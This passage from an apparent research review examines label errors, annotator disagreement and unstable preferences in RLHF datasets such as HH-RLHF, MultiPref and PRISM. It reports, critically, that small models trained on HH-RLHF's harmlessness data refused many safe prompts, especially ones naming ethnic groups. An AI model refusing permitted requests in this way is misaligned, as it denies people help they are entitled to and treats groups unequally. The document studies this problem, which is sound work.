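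Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth −1 to each of the 80% with high incomes and +20 to each of the others. Its average value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, yet 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. They prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it uses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise object to relying on binary comparisons when annotators differ in ways that aren't recorded.

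A reward model still ranks answers by their average value if hidden context acts like random noise. This holds when the context affects each answer's value independently and with the same distribution, and the noise meets a mild technical condition.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The team then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

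| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label favoured the harmful answer in a quarter of the pairs. This could happen without any annotator making a mistake, since a harmful answer can be the better one when judged only on helpfulness. Almost any way of averaging the two aims would give a result somewhere in between, so the experiment doesn't show that Borda count in particular is responsible. A small simulation in the same paper is better evidence for the theory, because its learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average value.

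### Experiments that reverse labels

Researchers can test the effect of wrong labels by reversing a known share of them before training. According to Xu and colleagues, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found in an early experiment that reversing a further 10% of preferences could reduce a model's win rate by 30%. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of a reference model, usually the model that training started from.

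Newer experiments with randomly reversed labels mostly found a more gradual decline. Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train two small models on each of two datasets, HH-RLHF and a collection of Reddit summaries, with GPT-5 as the judge. The four win rates ranged from 72.2% to 85.4% with the original labels, from 64.6% to 80.4% with 20% of the labels reversed, and from 54.5% to 69.8% with 40% reversed. All four models still improved on their starting points, which fits the prediction that random errors weaken what a model learns without reversing it.

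When Wang and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 20 answers, the one exception was a reward model trained with 40% of its labels reversed. Its choices won only 43.9% of the time, worse than the starting model's ordinary answers. The original labels contained errors, so the true error rate was probably above 40%. If a quarter of them were already wrong, reversing 40% at random would make 45% wrong, which leaves very little to learn from.

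Random errors should matter less as the dataset grows. Reversing a share $\eta$ of the labels at random multiplies the difference between the two sides by $1 - 2\eta$. For a close vote, detecting the difference then takes about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels, which is four times as many if 25% are reversed and 25 times as many if 40% are.

Duan and colleagues' results fit this well. They trained standard reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs, with and without 25% of the labels reversed. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

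| Model | Training pairs | Original labels | 25% reversed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5% | 61.1% | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2% | 67.3% | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | 75.7% | 67.5% | 8.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | 77.5% | 76.4% | 1.1 |

Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B both did better with 400,000 noisy pairs than with 40,000 original ones. Extra data helped less on new pairs from the training source, where the loss fell from 2.8 to 2.6 points for Gemma 2B and from 3.3 to 2.1 for Gemma 2 2B.

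Afsharrad and colleagues used grades from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Replacing a quarter of them with random grades lowered average RewardBench accuracy from 84.3% to 80.4%, and replacing three quarters lowered it to 72.2%. The drops are modest partly because a random grade often points in the right direction by chance, which makes it a milder error than a reversal. With binary labels, replacing three quarters with coin tosses would be equivalent to reversing 37.5% of them. Accuracy on safety questions fell less than the average, from 89.7% to 87.8% when half the grades were random. Judgements about safety may be easier to learn from a noisy dataset than finer differences in quality.

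In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved grades up or down one level with equal probability and found almost no loss, even when they changed every label. They call this "systematic shift noise" and conclude that their method absorbs systematic biases. But the errors were random and favoured neither answer, and a one-level shift cannot reverse a preference. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the method handles errors that consistently lean in one direction.

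### Whether uniform reversals resemble real errors

Most of these experiments reverse the labels on obvious comparisons as often as on close ones. Real annotators presumably make more mistakes on close comparisons, where a wrong label does less damage because the two answers are almost equally good. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the harm. They may also understate it, because their reversals never favour a particular kind of answer, and known errors often do. In the DICES conversations, for example, the expert chose "unsafe" where the crowd chose "safe" far more often than the other way round.

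Xu and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that labelling errors are unrelated to content, partly because long answers are tiring to judge. They therefore reversed labels according to features of each pair, such as the length of its answers. This had a large effect on the small model Pythia-1B when it was trained with direct preference optimisation on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the better answer is usually easy to identify.

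| Labels reversed | Accuracy on correctly labelled test pairs | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

With only 10% of the labels reversed, the model still ranked most test pairs correctly but wrote worse answers than before training. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues reversed the label on every pair whose features put it above a threshold, so the model saw consistently wrong labels for that kind of pair. This is the case in which errors affect more than half of a group. Real annotators would be unlikely to get a whole class of easy comparisons wrong.

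On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the same model's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 51.9% as the share of reversed labels rose to 40%. Its win rate fell from 67.0% to 56.4% at 20% reversals, then recovered to 64.4% at 40%. How accurately a model ranks given answers is evidently a poor guide to how well it writes its own. Xu and colleagues did not test uniform reversals on the same models and data, so their results do not show how much worse the feature-based errors are than uniform ones.

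*RLTHF* (2025) describes reversing only the labels that a trained model disputed, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the Reddit summaries. Direct preference optimisation then gave better results than with the original labels, whereas Wang and colleagues' random reversals of a similar share of labels made results worse. This suggests that many of the disputed labels were wrong, and that wrong labels are concentrated among those a trained model disputes. However, some of the disputed labels may have recorded a sincere minority preference. Reversing those would also make the dataset more consistent and easier to learn from, but it would count those annotators' votes for the answer they rejected.

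## Errors and disagreement in preference datasets

The disputed labels in HH-RLHF matter because developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models by 2024, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic published the dataset in 2022, with 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers and a single human choice for each pair. Published estimates suggest that a quarter or more of its labels may be wrong, which would be at least twice ImageNet's error rate. However, these estimates count labels that conflict with a model's output, and such labels can be correct.

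### The 39% estimate

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the highest estimate of noise in HH-RLHF in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a program for confident learning, on five preference datasets and counted every flagged item as noisy.

| Dataset | Annotators | Form of the original judgement | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | Score | 118,251 | 1.4% |
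| HelpSteer | People | Score | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Model | Score | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | Comparison | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | Comparison | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that noise is pervasive whoever the annotators are. The table shows a more striking difference between scores and comparisons. People annotated both HelpSteer, which uses scores, and HH-RLHF, which uses comparisons, yet the share Cleanlab flagged was about eleven times as large in HH-RLHF.

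A likely reason is that Cleanlab received each answer as a separate item, since 321,600 items is exactly twice HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs. Each answer was presumably labelled "good" if the annotator chose it and "bad" if not. But the annotators only judged which of two answers was better. Someone might choose an evasive answer over instructions for burglary, and elsewhere reject an equally evasive answer in favour of a clear refusal. Both choices are right, but they give similar answers opposite labels, which confident learning treats as a sign of error.

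A simple case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose annotators always pick the better of two answers, and the two answers vary in quality independently of each other. In a quarter of pairs, both answers are below the median, so a quarter of the chosen answers are too. Likewise, a quarter of the rejected answers are above the median. A perfect judge that rated each answer alone as above or below the median would therefore disagree with 25% of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, although none of them is wrong.

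The share is higher if the answers in a pair tend to be similar in quality, and reaches 39% if quality is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.77 within pairs. A classifier that adjusted its standard to each prompt could bring the share back to 25%, but an imperfect classifier would contradict more labels. So the 39% is compatible with either a very low or a high rate of label error. Even in the ten older test sets that Northcutt and colleagues audited, where each item had its own label, crowd workers confirmed only about half of the flagged errors.

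### Disputed labels and wrong labels

Other estimates come from keeping the two answers together and checking whether a reward model scores the annotator's choice higher. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) did this for all of HH-RLHF, using a small open reward model trained on the same pairs. The model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. An earlier version, trained only on other datasets, had done so in 43%. Training on HH-RLHF brought 26% of all pairs into agreement with their labels but moved another 8% out of agreement.

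A reward model also makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and the model identifies the better answer in 80% of pairs. It will disagree with 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the correct ones, or 23% of all labels. Only about one in six of the labels it disagrees with would be wrong.

Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each answer was helpful and whether it was harmless. In 73% of pairs, it rated the two answers the same on both criteria. In the other pairs, it agreed with the annotator 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model did, but only 34% of the time when neither did. If the pairs where it found a difference are spread evenly across the dataset, GPT-4 Turbo contradicted about 8% of all the human labels.

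A label is more suspect when it conflicts with the judgements of two models than with those of only one. But two models can share a bias, especially if they were trained on similar text, and Revel and colleagues suggest that these two may apply similar standards of helpfulness and harmlessness. The 73% is also hard to interpret because yes-or-no judgements miss differences of degree, so some of these pairs may have had a clearly better answer. However, when the researchers read pairs themselves, they also often found the answers hard to tell apart.

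*Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) treated GPT-4's judgments as the truth. The researchers had GPT-4 compare each pair in HH-RLHF four times, and accepted a choice as correct if GPT-4 made it at least three times. This tests whether GPT-4 is consistent, but a biased judge can easily be consistent. They then graded existing reward models against the cleaned labels and called several of them unreliable. One, Beaver-7B, matched 62% of the harmlessness labels but only 25% of the helpfulness labels. Guessing would match 50%, so Beaver-7B seems to have ranked the answers by a different standard rather than at random.

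Checking whether disputed labels are wrong requires someone to read the pairs. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for a sample of HH-RLHF in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. They first compared the labels with the choices of eight highly ranked reward models. For more than a quarter of the labels, few or none of the models made the same choice. New annotators then judged a sample of pairs and could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad".

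Some of the original labels were clearly wrong. In one conversation about dating, the user says board games are a great idea and asks for other activities. The rejected answer suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together, while the chosen one keeps discussing board games. Of the clear mistakes, 64% were in pairs where none of the eight reward models ranked the chosen answer higher, so this pattern is a useful sign of a labelling error.

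Many other doubtful labels came from disagreement or from pairs of bad answers, not from mistakes. Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% of the new annotators' disagreements to different thresholds (for instance, whether a weak answer is good enough to count as better), 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions such as requests for travel tips. When the new annotators agreed that both answers were bad, the main reasons were harmful suggestions (39%) and false or irrelevant information (36%). The original annotators could not reject both answers, even when neither was clearly the right choice, as when both explain how to cheat in an exam.

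Training on altered labels can also test whether disputed labels are the wrong way round. If they are, reversing them should work at least as well as deleting the pairs. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tried both on four datasets, using the votes of six reward models to find doubtful labels. When they deleted or reversed every label that a majority of the reward models disputed, deletion led to better models than reversal on all four datasets. On three of them, reversal gave worse results than the original labels, so many of the disputed labels there were probably not the wrong way round.

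HH-RLHF was the exception. Reversing the labels that a majority of the six reward models contradicted raised the trained model's average score from 6.00 to 7.01, and deleting those pairs raised it to 7.29. When Yeh and Li limited these changes to labels that all six contradicted, reversal did better than deletion, with 6.84 against 6.28. This supports the view that many HH-RLHF labels are the wrong way round, but it is not conclusive, because another reward model produced the scores and may score responses much as the six do.

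The results are also suspiciously inconsistent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the pairs that all six disputed lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but deleting the larger set disputed by a majority raised it to 8.48.

None of these figures is strictly a rate of label error. That concept is hard to apply to the harmlessness half of the task, because Anthropic deliberately gave its annotators no definition of harm that someone could later use to check their choices.

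### Why annotators prefer different answers

HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so it can't show how often people disagree. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore obtained the individual judgements behind two newer datasets that had previously been public only in aggregated form.

- **MultiPref** has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They chose the better answer or a tie, and marked their preference as slight or significant.
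- **HelpSteer2** has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They gave each answer a score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues count a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

A pair has "diverging preferences" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This applies to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. A version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, about as low as the published figures for toxicity. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out about 2,000 of the pairs because annotators disagreed strongly about them.

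These rates alone don't show whether annotators held different views or were careless. If four annotators each independently picked the wrong answer 12% of the time, they would disagree on about 40% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten types, grouped into four classes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

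| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
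| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An answer contains mistakes or nonsense | 14% | 24% |

The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is an example of an unclear task. One answer uses friendly prose to introduce the model as a database server, and the other shows a command line ready for input. The user could have wanted either. Disagreements about refusals are closer to disagreements about values. For example, one answer to a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet is that there are none, while the other lists some.

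Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' errors. The examples make this plausible, but the method could hardly have found otherwise. The class called "errors" covers mistakes in the chatbots' answers, and none of the ten types covers an annotator who skimmed the text or clicked the wrong button. Such a slip leaves no trace in the two answers, whereas most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length. It would help to know how often unanimous pairs show the same differences. The VariErr annotators gave their own reasons and later reviewed them, which is better evidence about what people meant. (People can also be inconsistent with themselves. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, left out the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.)

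The type of disagreement matters more for a model's values than the total amount. Most of the causes in the table concern style or the meaning of the request. Safety rarely comes up in HelpSteer2, but it does in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The 39% figure gives the same weight to a disagreement over the length of a recipe as to one over whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government.

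### Reward models and split votes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score the two responses in a pair closer together when annotators disagreed about them than when annotators were unanimous. They trained reward models on each dataset, using either the majority label or all the individual labels, and examined the models' scores for 500 new pairs.

One model, trained on labels merged across annotators to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores, scored two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The average difference between its scores was 1.57 when no annotator opposed the majority's choice and 1.34 when annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. Even when most annotators called the pair a tie, the difference was 0.86.

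Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the size of the gap identifies divided pairs, those with significant preferences on both sides. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. The standard reward models, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so the gaps were if anything slightly wider for divided pairs. Training on all the individual labels didn't help.

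The formula linking the gap to the vote doesn't hold here, because these pairs were new to the models. A reward model may learn that people usually prefer the more complete answer without learning when a sizeable minority would find it too long. Models can learn some of this, however. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, the best results rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with accuracy similar to the standard models'.

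Huang, Zong and colleagues make much the same criticism of direct preference optimisation in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, noting that it typically treats a pair of responses that divided annotators the same as one they all agreed on.

Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and in 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When people disagreed about a pair in which one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it tended to choose those that recommended professional help and reject those that plainly stated that the model could not comply.

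Zhang and colleagues then looked for divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests. Of the 50 prompts their method ranked most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. The grading model rated the complying answer higher in all 21 cases. If a developer used such a model to label preference pairs, the labels would consistently favour compliance on questions that divide people. This would systematically affect the values of a model trained on those labels, even though no annotator had been careless.

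### What "harmless" records

Anthropic's annotators produced HH-RLHF in two parts. For the helpful part, they asked a chatbot for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two, so the other became the "chosen" answer. The harmless part is about 27% of the full dataset, though Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an even split.

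Without a definition of harm, annotators understood the task in very different ways. Chehbouni and colleagues found prompts about violent crime and bestiality, but also "If you were eating alphabet soup, what would you write?" and a question about whether time only flows forward. In training, a preference label on the soup question counts as much as one on a prompt about violent crime. The subjects also range from theft and drugs to privacy and racist language, and Chehbouni and colleagues object that a single category of harm hides that these problems may need different remedies.

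They then examined the answers annotators had preferred. They developed three categories from 400 conversations, then labelled a random sample of 4,200, or 10% of the harmless part.

| Category | What the chosen answer does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains the problem and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to perform, for example by producing nonsense, repeating the question or not understanding it | 44.5% |
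| Harmful | Does what the provocation asked or expresses harmful opinions, but less badly than the alternative | 43.7% |

These figures don't mean that 88% of the labels are wrong, since an annotator who prefers nonsense to a racist rant has followed the instructions. The name "harmless" is misleading because it suggests an absolute property, when the label records only that the other answer was worse. This is a problem of construct validity, like the "toxic" label on a truthful accusation, but here annotators also could not reject both answers.

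The figure of 11.8% may also be too low. The auditors did all the labelling themselves, and only one of them judged each conversation. They counted requests for more information as failures, although asking what someone means can be a sensible response. Their categories suit provocations better than innocent questions. For example, a chatbot that suggests a word to write in alphabet soup has neither declined nor failed, and has done hardly any harm.

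Yeh and colleagues' findings partly support the audit. Their annotators worked separately and also found many pairs where both answers were harmful or useless. But Yeh and colleagues selected the pairs according to the votes of reward models, so their percentages aren't a second estimate of the 43.7%.

The damage a relative label does depends on how developers use it. In a comparison, "less harmful" is still useful information. Revel and colleagues estimated how a reward model's scores differed between answers that GPT-4 Turbo judged harmless and those it judged harmful, with other features held constant. Before training on HH-RLHF, the model scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. After training, it scored them 2.09 points higher. The model had learned roughly what was intended, even though the better answer in a pair was often poor.

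Before direct preference optimisation, developers often fine-tune the model to imitate the chosen answers, as both Chehbouni and colleagues and Yeh and Li did in their experiments. This step does not use the rejected answers, so the model learns to copy a chosen answer even when it was only the less bad of the two. If the audit is right, more than four in ten of the examples from the harmless part then teach the model to answer harmfully, and a similar share teach it to fail.

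### What small models learned to refuse

Chehbouni and colleagues tested the effect on three older models, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose models without extensive safety training so that they could trace new safety behaviour to the dataset. They trained each model on three versions of the data: the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered dataset that excluded every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

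The test was XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that look risky, for example because they contain the word "killing". Each model answered every prompt 25 times.

| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful only | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% | 26.0 |
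| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.08% | 1.40% | 1.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% | 28.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% | 22.2 |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.13% | 0.98% | 0.9 |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% | 36.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% | 37.9 |

Training on the harmless part made all three models much more likely to refuse unsafe prompts, as Anthropic intended. But they also refused between 16% and 34% of the safe prompts, which they had almost never done after training on the helpful part alone.

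Some of the answers counted as refusals were probably not refusals. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also occur in expressions of confusion such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 Large after full training, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest that the models learned to give failed answers because the preferred answers included many of them. If so, the labels had a lasting effect, but the models partly learned to be confused rather than cautious.

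To see whether refusals depended on who was mentioned, the team inserted each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination, making 2,500 prompts. After full training, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of the safe prompts that named African Americans and 88% of those that named Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Because the rest of each prompt stayed the same, the identity term must have affected the answer.

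The likely explanation is that the terms appear in different contexts in the training data. Words such as "young" and "old" appear more often in the helpful part, where people ask about food or holidays, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, where annotators were trying to provoke the chatbot. A model could learn from this to refuse when some groups are mentioned.

This could happen even if every pair were labelled correctly, because the association could come from the choice of prompts, much as stereotyped search results shaped ImageNet's pictures of people from the Bahamas. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about preference datasets than about label errors. It still shows a fault in the data spreading to new prompts, as premise 4 requires, and affecting how a model treats people.

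Removing the prompts with identity terms tested the explanation, with mixed results. GPT-2 Large then refused fewer safe prompts for nearly every term. On XSTest as a whole, though, its refusals fell by about 11 points on safe prompts and by 12 on unsafe ones, so it refused less in general but was no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts than before and fewer unsafe ones. Only OPT got better at telling them apart, by about a point.

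Filtering also shrank the training set, which could lower refusals regardless of what the removed examples mentioned. The researchers did not compare filtering with deleting the same number of pairs at random, the kind of control that made the *BabyLMs* experiment on toxic sentences convincing. They also stress that they did not intend the filtered dataset to be an improvement on the original.

These results bear on whether safety training must make models less helpful. Of 100 prominent papers citing the original work on HH-RLHF, about half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often describing it as unavoidable. Some conflict is real, since a fully helpful chatbot would explain how to commit a murder. But refusing an innocent question because it names an ethnic group doesn't make anyone safer, so at least this part of the trade-off may come from the data.

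The gap between 92% and 20% is weak evidence of how often a current chatbot would refuse such prompts. The three test models are tiny by today's standards and learned their safety behaviour from this dataset alone. A commercial model learns from far more varied examples, often with written rules about when to refuse.

### Preference data beside older datasets

The figures below come from different tasks and methods, so they can't rank the datasets by quality. Preference datasets most resemble the older datasets in their disagreement and contested categories. Label errors are easier to check in the older datasets, because an auditor can look at a photograph or compare two texts, whereas the annotators of HH-RLHF left nothing comparable to check their choices against. Premise 5 is therefore well supported for disagreement and contested categories, but uncertain for label error.

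| | Older datasets | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | About 12% of ImageNet's validation labels, and 6–21% of labels in samples from four text datasets | Some clear mistakes in HH-RLHF, but no comparable rate. Revel and colleagues' reward model disputes 26% of labels, and Cleanlab flags 39% of single answers |
| Annotator disagreement | Three-to-two splits on 28% of Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets | Diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs |
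| Contested category | "Toxic" can cover a rude but truthful accusation | "Harmless" can cover a harmful answer if the alternative was worse |
| Limits of the format | One label per ImageNet image, although a third of the images have several valid classes | No option to reject both answers in HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues judged 43.7% of the chosen "harmless" answers harmful |
| Effect on a trained model | A classifier marked 46.3% of AAE tweets without the "offensive" label as offensive, against 9.0% in white-aligned English | GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts naming African Americans, against 20% for "older" |

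## Whether a preference label records a preference

Estimates of error and disagreement in preference data usually assume that each annotator preferred one of the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (earlier titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's preferences. An annotator with no view about two answers must still pick one. That label isn't exactly wrong, since there was no preference for it to misreport, but it gives a reward model no information about anyone's values. In the dataset it looks the same as a firm preference.

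### The argument

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, RLHF assumes that people have preferences about a model's answers, that the annotation task captures them, and that combining labels recovers the right signal when people disagree. Researchers who study annotator disagreement mostly challenge the last assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues use older work on surveys and decision-making to challenge the other two.

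People can answer survey questions on which they hold no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when surveys repeated the same policy questions months apart, many people's answers were almost uncorrelated. He called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and results change considerably when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

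People also form their answers on the spot. They judge a treatment with a 90% survival rate differently from one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Some choose A over B but give B the higher score when asked to rate each one.

Annotators with settled views may still read a criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical. Each may label sincerely and consistently, but their labels don't measure the same thing.

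Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether labels record preferences before deciding how to combine them. They don't claim that preference data is useless. Their argument depends on how common these effects are in annotation, which can't be determined from surveys about policy, because an annotator at least has both answers on the screen, whereas a survey respondent may never have thought about the subject.

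### Four kinds of answer

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants rated each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these cases into four categories.

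| Category | What lies behind the score | Example of an answer | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever seems important | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A misreading of the answer or the task | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47 and 1 | 4 |
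| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 1 |

The reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, so the score may depend on which thought comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at conflicting scores, so settled preferences can't appear in the table, and the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the conflicts, not 57% of PRISM.

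The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. To call a score a non-attitude, they had to decide that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the answer. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as support for their scheme, but they assigned the categories partly by type of content.

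Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, while 26 involved stock social phrases or plain facts. An arbitrary score for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is unlikely to affect a model's values much. These cases therefore offer little evidence for the paper's claim that unstable answers are common on the value-laden questions that matter most for alignment.

### Conflicting scores from the same person

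Ghafouri and colleagues also report that in 136 pairs of similar items in PRISM (19.9%), the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of these pairs had the same answer as well as the same prompt. In the others, the person may have liked one answer better, which is what PRISM was meant to record.

An appendix gives a much higher rate of 54.9%, based on 43,933 pairs. Pairing the competing answers to each opening prompt would produce roughly that many pairs, since participants saw up to four answers at once. If the pairs were formed this way, most of these "conflicts" are ordinary preferences between answers. The rate also barely changes with prompt similarity. It is 54.8% for identical prompts and about 51%, calculated from the published counts, for prompts with a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.7. If unstable views caused most of the conflicts, identical prompts should produce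 far fewer of them than loosely related ones.

The 44 exact repeats avoid this problem but have others. PRISM's participants rated answers in groups, so the same greeting might have scored 10 beside better replies and 100 beside worse ones. After the opening turn, they saw two answers from the same model, which could be identical. Some of the repeated prompts, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", are replies that people would rarely type twice, so these repeats may be two copies of one answer on the same screen, scored differently. Those scores would still express a preference without a basis, but they would not show that anyone's view had changed over time.

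The other dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores for seven pairs of similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%).

Many of these differences were reasonable. Li and colleagues had a language model write variants of each prompt that kept its core meaning but differed in harm. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt clearly worse than the other in four of the seven pairs. In about 106 of the 240 conflicts, the annotator correctly gave the worse prompt the higher score.

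A stricter count includes only differences of more than 30 points between prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues consider equivalent, and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction for the other pairs. This gives 78 inconsistent comparisons, or 11.6%. Some are hard to defend. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. "Maximise power" may sound less like sabotage, but it is hard to see how suppressing a reactor's shutdown could be completely harmless.

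Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the ratings do reflect individual views. GPT-4.1's predictions of a person's ratings were off by 19.6 points on average when it was given 100 of that person's other ratings, and by 25.4 points when it was given the whole group's average ratings instead. If most ratings were non-attitudes, a person's own ratings should have helped less. But part of the improvement may come from learning how each person uses the scale, since someone can consistently give high scores without having thought much about harm.

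### Asking for the same preference again

A more direct test is to ask people to repeat a choice later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later to repeat 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

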